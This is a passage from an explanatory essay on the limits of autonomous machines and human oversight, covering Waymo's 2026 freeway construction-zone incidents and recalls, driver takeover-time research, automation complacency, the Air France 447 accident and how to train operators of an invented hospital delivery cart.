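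These numbers are invented, but they show why a staffing level based on ordinary days can fail in a power cut. It assumes that requests for help arrive independently, much as Ariane 5's backup unit relied on the two units not failing together. If the San Francisco cars stalled because they were waiting for staff to help, the main failure was this false assumption. The main failure was instead an unhandled exception if the software could not work out what to do at an unlit traffic light even with help available.

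Apollo Go, the driverless taxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a stoppage in Wuhan in spring 2026. How to classify such a stoppage depends on its cause. Losing contact with a central server would break an assumption about the network, while a defective update would be a fault. In either case, stopping may be a reasonable fallback for one car but a bad one for hundreds, which can block the streets.

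Even one stopped car can do harm if it blocks an emergency vehicle. In March 2026 a Waymo taxi blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) points out that no remote helper had resolved the problem before a police officer got in and drove the car away. The fallback of stopping protected the car from a collision but wasn't designed around other vehicles' need for the road.

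### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Freeways normally have no pedestrians or traffic lights, but they do have roadworks. The events up to June in the table come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come mainly from *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026), *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

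| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars. |
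| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive new software. Some freeway driving resumes on 25 June. |
| End of July | Waymo prepares to return to Bay Area freeways. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight more incidents in closed lanes. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction zone on US 101, apparently among those eight incidents. |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass police who are slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo changes its operating limits to reduce encounters with closures. |
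| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes. |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Waymo pauses freeway rides in every state. |
| 20 November | Waymo announces a recall of 4,488 cars, with a permanent remedy still to come. |

Waymo said that in the May incidents its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. If it gave too much weight to other hazards, the software could have detected the cones correctly and still sent the car between them. The June update improved recognition and ranked construction zones above other hazards. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

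If the software can mark a lane as open or closed, a closure changes a value rather than the structure, even though the car's map shows a road that is no longer available. The June update suggests that Waymo's software could represent construction zones, so the main limit here seems to be a failure to recognise them. The hazard rule is a different problem, an error in choosing between two known dangers.

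In an interview relayed by Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?*, Koopman argued that Waymo's cars have struggled with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, since the company moved to software that learns the whole driving task from examples. A familiar object in an unusual context can mislead such a system. If he is right, the false assumption came from the training data, where a gap wide enough for a car was usually a place to drive. His explanation fits the incidents, but Waymo's June report does not confirm it.

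Braking and remote help are also less useful as fallbacks at higher speeds. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 9 metres to stop from 40 km/h and about 55 metres from 100 km/h. If a remote helper takes ten seconds to answer, a car that keeps moving covers about 110 metres at the lower speed and 280 at the higher one. The June repair made remote staff better able to help a car inside a construction zone, but the car may pass the workers before that help arrives.

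The operating limits of 6 November failed within three days. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), they were meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closures. A limit on a robot's operation is only useful if the robot or its staff can tell when it applies, which is difficult for closures without up-to-date information about each one. Keeping the cars off freeways altogether is much easier, because freeways have fixed locations on the map.

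### Instructions from police officers

The police on Interstate 280 were running a *traffic break*, in which one or more patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. This gives crews time to remove debris or clear an accident. The Waymo taxi drove onto the shoulder to get past, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by his first traffic break in California. He stayed behind the police car anyway, because an officer weaving across the road obviously didn't want to be passed. This is close to what Clarke meant by common sense. But traffic breaks are routine in California, so it is less clear that failing to anticipate one was excusable.

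The software may have had no handler for this exception, or it may have had one but failed to recognise the exception. Waymo's June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the recall report mentions the improvement only for cars that detect a possible construction zone. A traffic break on an otherwise normal freeway may not have triggered the improved response.

A second recall in November concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo taxi correctly stopped at an officer's signal. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and once they had gone, the taxi drove into the junction without permission and hit another vehicle. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that Waymo found the software did not reliably keep following an instruction while the person who gave it was out of view. A May crash report to NHTSA from Austin seems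 to describe the same collision, at 8 mph and with no reported injuries.

This is a fairly clear case of a false tacit assumption, that an order lapses when its source disappears. Uber's software failed in a comparable way when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions. Waymo completed the repair on 6 November, according to The Straits Times (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*). The repair is too recent to show whether it has worked, particularly as Waymo knew of only one collision with this cause.

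### Repair by successive recalls

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June recall as the sixth for Waymo's fleet. Earlier recalls dealt with the school buses, the floods, towed vehicles, and low-speed collisions involving chains, gates and utility poles. The two November recalls bring the total to at least eight.

Hogan expects engineers to keep making progress by solving each problem as it comes up. Fixing cars by recall has an advantage over teaching human drivers. Once Waymo had a correction for the school bus problem, it updated the whole fleet in less than two weeks. That speed is dangerous when an update is wrong, and the school bus problem began with an update.

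The freeway record is the strongest evidence against relying on this method. Waymo tried three times between April and early November to fix the problem, and new incidents followed each attempt. The first attempt dealt with closed ramps, whereas in May the cars drove between cones, so a narrow correction may have worked for the situation it addressed. The June update was broader, but cars still entered closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) also stressed that the November incidents came after corrective action.

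Waymo listed 13 incidents in April and May and 11 in October and November. It expanded its freeway service to Miami in May and to Austin in September. Without the number of freeway miles in each period, nobody can tell whether the incident rate rose or fell, so these counts don't show whether the updates helped.

### Waymo's injury figures

Waymo claims that its cars, driving with no one at the wheel, have had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause an injury than human-driven vehicles. Earlier in 2026 it claimed to be 13 times safer in crashes involving pedestrians, or 92% fewer such crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reported that this figure came from 170 million miles of Waymo's own data.

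Waymo says it compares its cars with statistically comparable human benchmarks. A fair benchmark has to cover similar streets in the same cities, because crash rates vary widely between city streets, country roads and freeways. It also has to count the same kinds of crashes. People often don't report small collisions, which makes human drivers look safer than they are and Waymo look worse by comparison. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, but there are fewer of them, so estimates based on them are less precise.

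A moderate error in the benchmark would not reverse the result. If the human injury rate that Waymo uses were 50% too high, a stated rate of 100 would mean a true rate of about 67, and Waymo's rate of 18 would still be 73% lower. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so 170 million miles are too few for a firm comparison of deaths.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports, from the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Both can be true. For example, crashes would triple if the cars drove four times as far and their crash rate fell by a quarter. The analysis compares Waymo with its own past, so it does not confirm the claimed advantage over human drivers.

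The figures also depend on what counts as harm. In January 2026 a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 17 mph, braked and stopped almost at once, and the child reported minor injuries. A remote helper called the emergency services before directing the car to the kerb, which is much closer to what Koopman had recommended after the Cruise accident. This collision counts as a crash with injuries, but the 11 incidents in closed lanes hurt nobody, so neither figure includes them.

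### Safer on average and wrong in the same place

A low average can hide a high risk in a rare situation, even if every crash is counted. If a share q of all miles involves the rare situation, then

average crash rate = (1 − q) × rate in ordinary driving + q × rate in the rare situation

Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles everywhere, and a driverless taxi has 0.7 in ordinary driving. Suppose also that one mile in 10,000 passes a closed lane, where the taxi has 200 per million miles, 50 times the human rate. The taxi's average is then 0.9999 × 0.7 + 0.0001 × 200, or about 0.72, which is still 82% below the human rate. The miles past closed lanes raise the average by only 0.02, even though people working in those lanes would be far safer if humans were driving past.

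A large fleet makes rare mistakes regularly. If one trip in 100,000 ends up in a closed lane, a fleet making half a million trips a week will average five such cases a week. A person making 1,000 trips a year would average one a century.

Cars with the same software also tend to repeat one another's mistakes, whereas human drivers differ enough that one driver's mistake at a set of cones is a poor guide to what the next driver will do. On 18 May seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area, and on 5 November three entered the same construction zone. One car's mistake does not change how the next car drives unless the software or the remote staff pass on a warning in time.

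The average also combines people who face different risks. Passengers and pedestrians may benefit greatly from the cars' ordinary driving, while road workers face most of the danger from mistakes in construction zones. A lower injury total is a good reason to keep the service, but not a reason for road workers to accept a risk that the company could avoid by using other roads.

California's order bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but lets the service on city streets continue. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. At the end of November, the company was still working on the fix for the closed-lane problem, and its driverless cars remained off the freeways.

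## Relying on a human to take over

Uber kept an employee at the wheel of its test cars, and Waymo's taxis can ask remote staff for help. Both companies rely on a person to handle what the robot cannot, which is the usual answer to the limits of robots. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, describes such a person as a safety function. Anyone who relies on a safety function has to show that it works reliably, but according to the paper, discussions of autonomous systems often skip this step.

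The usual answer needs four premises:

1. The person learns that the robot needs help while there is still time to act.
2. The person understands what is happening.
3. The person still has the skill to deal with it.
4. The person has the authority and the controls to act.

If each of the four premises holds in 90% of emergencies, independently of the others, all four hold in only about 66% (0.9⁴). In practice they are linked, because someone who gets little notice also has little time to understand what is happening. If the failures tend to coincide, the share of successful rescues is higher than 66%, but it cannot exceed 90%.

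### How quickly drivers take over

Most measurements of notice and takeover time come from drivers of partly automated cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 76 metres in 2.72 seconds.

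Comparing conditions within the same study shows what speeds drivers up or slows them down:

| Comparison | Average difference in takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, compared with not holding one | +1.33 s |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request, compared with a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

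The last figure rests on five studies at most. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a model in which each factor multiplies the takeover time. The model gives 2.15 seconds when the request is urgent and includes a sound, and the driver is looking at something else but has free hands. A handheld device multiplies this time by e^0.231 ≈ 1.26, and having to take other road users into account multiplies it by e^0.182 ≈ 1.20. With both, the estimate is about 3.25 seconds.

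Drivers take over more slowly when they are given more time. The longest average takeover time, almost 20 seconds, came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats first, so a slow takeover may be a careful one. In some studies, drivers with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

A car should not be designed around the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, because crashes come from the slowest drivers, who barely affect an average. If one driver in a thousand were asleep and took a minute, the mean would rise by less than 0.06 seconds. The averages also leave out participants who never reacted at all. Only five of the studies used a real car, and in most of them the same participants went through several conditions, which gave many of them recent practice that a driver who has to take over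 once a year would not have.

The measured time also starts only when the operator has something to react to. In Tempe, Uber's software sounded its warning 0.2 seconds before impact. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, a research review, lists silent failures, in which the automation gives no warning, among the influences on takeover time. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest notifying the operator when a machine reaches the edge of its design domain, but concede that this edge may be hard to detect. The first premise therefore depends on the robot's monitors, which miss some problems and raise false alarms.

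### Help from a distance

A remote helper usually starts without knowing what is happening at the scene. Clare Mutzenich and colleagues argued in a 2021 article, *Updating Our Understanding of Situation Awareness in Relation to Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*, that such operators have to work this out through a screen, without the movement and sound that a driver in the car would notice. Suppose it takes five seconds to connect a helper, fifteen for the helper to understand the situation and five to answer. In those 25 seconds, a taxi travelling at 100 km/h would cover nearly 700 metres, while one waiting safely at the kerb would only be delayed.

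Remote help therefore suits robots that can stop and wait. The hospital cart usually can, and if the porter needs two minutes to look at the camera image, the medicines arrive two minutes late. Even then, someone has to be free to respond, and there may not be enough people when a whole fleet needs help at once, as in the San Francisco power cut.

A person who has time to answer can still answer wrongly. In January 2026, a remote helper wrongly told a stationary Waymo taxi in Austin to pass a school bus, and the taxi did so. The second premise apparently failed, although the first and fourth held.

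### Watching a machine that rarely fails

A person who supervises a robot continuously could take over without being asked, but only if they are paying attention. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals. He had volunteers watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour.

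Automation makes this worse when the person has other work. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh gave 24 volunteers a simulated flying task. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges for faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. When the system's reliability stayed constant, they caught about 33% of those faults. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about 82%. In a second experiment, people whose only task was watching the gauges caught nearly all the faults the system missed.

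The volunteers could evidently see the faults, but they checked less often when the machine behaved consistently and they had other tasks to do. Psychologists call this *complacency*, though some of it is reasonable. A porter who has watched ten thousand uneventful trips has good evidence that the next one will be uneventful too, and watching the cart takes time from other work. Faults were far more common in the experiment than in most real machines, and people would probably check even less often if faults were rarer.

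The NTSB described the Uber employee's long glances at her phone as a typical effect of automation complacency. Alexander and colleagues expect similar trouble with drones, because supervising one is more like running a nuclear or chemical plant than like flying. They quote the psychologist James Reason, who considered the plant operator's job, with its long quiet periods and sudden emergencies, "wholly ill-matched to the strengths and weaknesses of human cognition".

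### Automation surprise and mode confusion

An attentive operator may still misunderstand the machine. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, used the term *automation surprise* for cases in which an automatic system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator expected. Woods (2015), in *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems*, writes that operators at such moments ask what the system is doing, why, what it will do next and how to stop it.

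A common cause is *mode confusion*. A mode is a setting that changes what a command does. Suppose the porter can steer the hospital cart with a joystick. Pushing the stick forward moves the cart in driving mode and opens the drawer in loading mode. If the porter believes the cart is in loading mode when it is in driving mode, he may drive it into a patient. The risk increases if the cart changes mode by itself, for instance after a minute without commands, because the porter then can't rely on remembering that he switched it.

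French investigators thought mode confusion was the most likely explanation for an Airbus crash near Strasbourg in 1992. The pilots probably meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the digits they entered as 3,300 feet per minute, a descent about four times as steep.

Woods attributes such surprises to what he calls literal-minded machines. A machine acts correctly according to its model of the world but cannot determine whether that model matches its actual situation, so a person has to notice and correct any mismatch. The machine's builders then tend to report that it performed as designed and that the operator behaved erratically, which may be accurate but would not help the next operator.

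A machine's explanations can also fail. Larwood and colleagues describe an imaginary program that advises air traffic controllers on the order in which aircraft should land. Its advice might change too often, make no sense to the controller or take too long to understand. After a few such experiences, a controller may ignore good advice, or follow bad advice without understanding it. They offer no data on how often either happens, but the example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to give an earlier landing to an aircraft that was short of fuel.

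### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known argument about skill comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied people controlling industrial processes. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is only a few pages long. Its central argument can be set out like this:

1. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. They leave the operator the rest, including the failures nobody planned for.
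2. To deal with those failures, the operator needs manual skill and a working knowledge of the process.
3. People keep such skill and knowledge by using them often and seeing the results.
4. Automation removes most of the occasions for using them.
5. So the operator is least practised when the machine fails, which is also when the job is likely to be hardest.

The conclusion is ironic because designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then rely on a person when the automation fails. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of automated plants had once run them by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. A new automatic system may therefore look safer than it will later prove.

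The third step is the most open to challenge, since deliberate practice in training might replace everyday use. The argument also does not prove that automation makes a job more dangerous overall. Suppose the automation on some machine fails once in 10,000 hours. If a well-practised operator handles 99% of the failures, one failure goes unhandled every million hours. If an unpractised operator handles 80%, one goes unhandled every 50,000 hours. That is twenty times as often, but it could still be an improvement if people working by hand caused an accident every 10,000 hours. It would be wrong, though, to claim the million-hour figure for a machine with an unpractised operator.

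### Authority without the means to use it

People usually keep formal authority, as Clarke wanted, but Woods warns that automation creates gaps between responsibility and authority. For example, a remote helper who may respond to a car's requests for guidance but cannot drive it is responsible for a good outcome but has only some of the means to achieve it.

Alexander and colleagues accept that having one person in charge of an autonomous machine is often legally and politically convenient, but they warn that it encourages a poor approach to safety because it leads people to look for a single place to put the blame. An organisation that blames the operator for every failure has less reason to ask whether anyone could have succeeded with the controls provided.

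### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French air accident investigators, BEA, published their findings in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The evidence about the aircraft is excellent because searchers recovered both flight recorders from the seabed after almost two years, with 1,300 kinds of data and two hours of cockpit sound. BEA had to infer what the pilots thought, and it usually presents these conclusions as inferences.

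The aircraft was crossing a belt of tropical storms at night when the captain left for his rest period, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The one on the right, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one on the left had 6,547. About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected.

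| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | An alarm sounds. The right-hand copilot takes the controls, and soon pulls the nose up. |
| 5 s | A stall warning sounds briefly. |
| 11 s | The left-hand copilot says, "we've lost the speeds". |
| 31 s | The speed display on the left works again. |
| 45 s | The left-hand copilot starts calling the captain. |
| 46 s | The stall warning returns and lasts for 54 seconds. The right-hand copilot applies full thrust and keeps pulling the nose up. |
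| about 1 min | All three speed displays agree again. |
| 1 min 37 s | The captain comes back. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The copilot had instead climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, which slowed the aircraft. If thrust only balances drag, an aircraft flying at 240 metres per second that climbs 914 metres (3,000 feet) slows to √(240² − 2 × 9.81 × 914) ≈ 199 metres per second. This aircraft slowed further because its thrust was at first too low even for level flight.

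The crew were alerted to a problem at once, but not to its cause. The flight control computers detected the blocked probes with a check designed for that purpose. The pilots' screen displayed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but showed no message about the airspeed measurements. It also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have suggested that the danger was flying too fast.

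Several other signals made a correct understanding harder:

- With the speed measurements rejected, the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. The left-hand copilot read this out, but the other may not have taken in what it meant.
- The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that indicate where to point the nose, vanished and then came back in a different mode. It now called for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Neither pilot mentioned the change.
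- The stall warning stopped when the measured speeds became invalid, as they did deep in the stall. When the copilot finally lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again, so it sounded just after he did the right thing.

Nobody in the cockpit mentioned a stall. The BEA thinks the right-hand copilot may have believed the aircraft was going too fast, since he reduced thrust twice and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he also applied full thrust for a while, which would make sense in a stall but worked against his other actions.

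All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed within about fifteen months. They knew the failure was coming, and the speeds disagreed without the many messages that appeared over the Atlantic. Both copilots had also practised approaching a stall, but at low altitude and expecting the warning, and neither had been taught to fly by hand in cruise. This fits Bainbridge's argument closely, because the autopilot did nearly all the flying at the altitude where the crew suddenly had to take over.

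It was also unclear who was in charge. The captain had only implied that the less experienced copilot was his deputy, and in practice the other copilot began to lead. Neither could easily see how the other was moving his sidestick. At one point the left-hand copilot took over the controls, and the right-hand copilot took them back almost immediately without saying so.

The accident does not show that such takeovers usually fail. BEA studied earlier flights on which Airbus crews lost their speed readings in cruise, and concluded that this did not endanger the aircraft as long as its pitch and thrust stayed roughly the same. But almost all the crews who heard a stall warning on those flights also thought it irrelevant, although none of them had pulled the nose up so far. This makes it hard to blame the accident on three unusual pilots.

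### Joint work in place of a handover

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman, Woods and Matthew Johnson propose a different relationship between people and machines. They distinguish two meanings of "autonomy": *self-sufficiency*, a machine's ability to manage without help, and *self-directedness*, its freedom to act without outside control. People trust a machine too much if they give it more freedom than its abilities justify, but they can also use it too little. Bradshaw and his colleagues think NASA did this with its early Mars rovers, when a large team of engineers planned the rovers' every move.

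Balancing a machine's capability and freedom isn't enough, because a machine with plenty of both can still cause trouble if the people around it cannot tell what it is doing. Bradshaw and colleagues call this "strong silent automation", a term they take from Woods. They compare it to a coworker who is excellent at working alone but hopeless at coordinating with anyone else.

They also reject the idea that a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. Someone who used to carry medicines and now supervises a cart has new work, such as setting its goals and checking its progress. The alternative is *interdependence*, in which person and machine depend on each other's strengths throughout a task. In its closest form, both contribute all the time, so the idea of handing the task over no longer applies.

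In the Airbus, this might have meant showing the pilots that the speed measurements had begun to disagree, and which pitch and thrust the autopilot had been holding. The crew could then have kept those settings while they looked for the cause. BEA suggests that a display of the wing's angle to the air might also have helped. The hospital cart's dispatch screen could show the planned route before the cart leaves, so that a nurse could remove the corridor next to the isolation ward.

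The proposal addresses Bainbridge's concerns better than a faster alarm would, because people who take part continuously get practice and know what is happening. Alexander and colleagues hoped for control methods of this kind, partly because they would keep operators awake. But Bradshaw and colleagues rely on argument and earlier studies. They report no experiment in which joint work outperformed a handover, and they leave the design of such systems for later.

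Joint work is also expensive. In the earlier example, 600 taxis each need one minute of help every four hours, which keeps an average of 2.5 helpers busy. If each taxi needed a tenth of somebody's attention all the time, the company would need 60 people on every shift. Companies automate largely to save wages, so they will be tempted to keep relying on handovers and pocket the saving. This fits a law that Woods formulated with Erik Hollnagel, which says that any improvement in a system soon becomes a reason to demand more from it.

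### When there is no time or nobody there

Some robots have to work without human help. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars and can take more than twenty, so a controller on Earth cannot correct a landing. NASA designed its Remote Agent software to direct distant spacecraft in this situation. Bradshaw and colleagues describe Remote Agent and also accept that minimising human involvement makes sense for some factory jobs, but they object to treating such cases as the model for all others.

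Some emergencies leave a person too little time to take over. When Uber's software recognised an emergency in Tempe, 1.2 seconds remained before the crash, less than half the average takeover time in the 129 studies. Ariane 5 broke up little more than two seconds after its guidance failed. No form of cooperation would have let a person intervene usefully at that point in either case. People can still help beforehand, by deciding where the robot may go and which conditions should make it slow down, but the robot has to handle the last seconds itself.

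For these robots, the fallback has to be safe without anyone's help. Alexander and colleagues recommend starting every safety analysis from a system without its pure safety features, including any operator who is there only for safety. The hospital could apply this by assuming the porter will not answer for half an hour. A cart waiting beside the wall would then delay some medicines, but if it stopped in a fire doorway it would be a hazard the whole time, and the hospital would need to change where it stops before relying on anyone to move it.

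## What operator training should convey, and what it achieves

The hospital could reprogram its cart to wait beside a wall, away from fire doors. The porter would still have to recognise a wet floor as a danger to the cart, decide whether to stop it, and know that he is allowed to. Somebody has to teach him this, because he won't learn it by watching the cart complete thousands of ordinary trips.

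### From the robot's limits to the content of training

The limits of a robot suggest what to teach. An operator should be able to answer six questions:

1. *Which conditions does the robot take for granted?* The manual lists some of them, such as dry floors. It omits the tacit ones, such as open glass doors, so the maker's engineers and the porters have to look for those by walking the route together.
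2. *What can't it sense?* For each hazard they think of, the engineers can check whether any sensor would give a different reading. If none would, a person has to watch for that hazard.
3. *What does it do when it can't continue?* A fallback is an action too, and people nearby should expect it. Nobody should stand in front of a cart that is about to pull over.
4. *Which outward signs come before a failure?* Someone in the corridor can notice that the cart has passed twice with the same delivery, even if no monitor has raised an alarm.
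5. *Which changes at the site call for a new assessment?* Robin Murphy's five kinds of change, described earlier, work well as a checklist: the robot, its mission, its surroundings, the people and the people's own working conditions. In her slides *A User-Centric Perspective on Robust Autonomy in Unstructured Environments*, she counts a single change on this list as enough to make a use of the robot novel.
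6. *Who may overrule it?* Clarke points out that Asimov's laws give no person's command special status, so anybody can cancel anybody else's order. A hospital needs a clearer rule, especially for the moment when a nurse wants the cart to stop and a pharmacist wants it to hurry.

### A one-page briefing for the hospital cart

The briefing below is for nurses and porters. Like the cart, it is invented, and nobody has tested it. Each line pairs a fact with an action, because a nurse who knows only that the laser scans at shin height would still have to work out what to do while the cart is moving.

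| What you need to know | What to do |
|---|---|
| The cart can't detect water on the floor. | If it is heading for a spill, press the red button and call the porters' desk. |
| It detects glass badly and needs the glass doors open. | Call the desk before you close one. |
| It has no information about infection. | Call the desk before a ward goes into isolation. Don't use the cart there until the desk confirms the new route. |
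| It can't tell that a patient or family needs quiet. | Stop it at the ward door and collect the medicines there. |
| It can't judge which patient needs a medicine more. | If two wards want the same dose, call the pharmacist. |
| If something blocks its way, it waits a minute and then takes another corridor. | Clear its path if you can, and keep out of its way when it turns. |
| If the lift and the ramp are both out of use, it may drive back and forth. | If it passes you twice with the same delivery, stop it and call the desk. |
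| After a fire alarm it should wait beside a wall. | If it blocks a door and you are not in danger, pull the release handle and push it clear. |
| It may give no warning before something goes wrong. | If it looks wrong to you, stop it. You don't need to explain why. |
| Anyone may stop it. Only the desk may restart it. | If the desk doesn't answer within five minutes, take the medicines out and carry them. |
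| New software, heavier loads, building work or new staff can make these instructions wrong. | Tell the desk. A supervisor will walk the route with the cart before it goes back to work. |

Stopping and restarting have different rules because mistakes in them have different costs. It makes sense to stop the cart if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that it is heading for trouble, L is the loss that a stop would prevent and c is the cost of a needless stop. If a needless stop wastes five minutes of staff time, and pulling the cart out of a flood takes 500, then a nurse should press the button whenever p is above 5/500, or 1%. She will usually turn out to be wrong, and the hospital has to accept that. If it complains about needless stops, people will wait until they are sure, which may be too late. Restarting is riskier, since the cart may have stopped for a reason the nurse can't see, so the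 decision belongs to someone who can check the cart's camera and its route.

### Warnings compared with experience

A hospital could hand out this page and consider its staff trained. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested in 2008 whether a warning about failures is enough. Their experiment worked like this:

1. They recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. In a four-hour session, the students learned to find and repair faults by hand.
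2. On another day, the students received an automatic aid, which raised an alarm when a fault occurred, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned everybody that the aid could fail and that they should check it.
3. For half the students, the aid handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the others it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter made sure that they learned about both.
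4. Everybody then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Warned only | Warned and trained on missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |

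The warning alone did little to prepare students for the first missed fault. On the second, those who had only been warned did about as well as those trained on failures, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first. Training on failures let students learn that lesson when a mistake did no harm. The groups were small (80% and 18% would match 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11), so the size of the effect is uncertain.

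The training had no effect on whether students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% did, with almost no difference between the groups. Those who spotted the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, while those who missed it had checked 49%. But a fifth of those who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to reject it.

In an earlier experiment, the same laboratory exposed trainees to wrong diagnoses instead. Bahner and colleagues report that those trainees checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine is unreliable and keep relying on its other functions, which is sensible if those are reliable. So practice with false alarms won't teach the porter to look for floods that cause no alarm. He has to practise with both,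 and also with a cart that reports "blocked corridor" when its wheel has jammed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, however, found complacency in experts as well as beginners. It concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid's alarms and advice without enough checking. Training can still reduce such errors. In the spacecraft experiment, training on missed faults cut the share of people who made the first oversight by about three-quarters, but nearly one in five still made it. A hospital that needs somebody to catch every flood therefore can't rely on training alone.

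### What people forget

Matthias Beggiato followed what drivers remember over a longer period in his doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes when interacting with in-vehicle automation*. He studied adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps its distance from the car ahead, but can't handle every situation because its sensors are limited. He divided 51 drivers into three equal groups. The first group read a correct description of the system, the second read an idealised description that left out its problems, and the third read a description that added problems which never occurred. All the drivers then used the same cruise control on the same 56 km of simulated motorway, three times within six weeks.

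Beggiato also measured how often the participants worked on a visual task during the drives. A driver who expects trouble should put such a task aside. The correctly informed drivers did so when a difficult situation came up, but the drivers given the idealised description did so only after they had met the problem once. Their trust in the system fell over the six weeks and did not recover. Trust grew steadily in the correctly informed group, although these drivers met the same problems. This is good evidence against sellers' worry that a frank briefing will put people off.

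Drivers in the third group tended to forget the invented problems, and by the second drive they were already less watchful. Forgetting a problem that doesn't exist is harmless, but a driver can't tell an imaginary limit from a real one that hasn't come up yet. In a second study, Beggiato had 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then drive a real car with cruise control over the same route ten times in two months. Their trust and acceptance settled after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. The real limits they had read about but never encountered also tended to disappear from their understanding of the system.

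The porters will forget about floods in the same way. If the cart gets into trouble about once every fifty days, as in the earlier example, and ten porters share the supervision equally, each will meet a real problem only about once every 500 days. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders of a system's limits, for instance on the car's display. A monthly drill would give each porter about 16 practice failures in the same 500 days.

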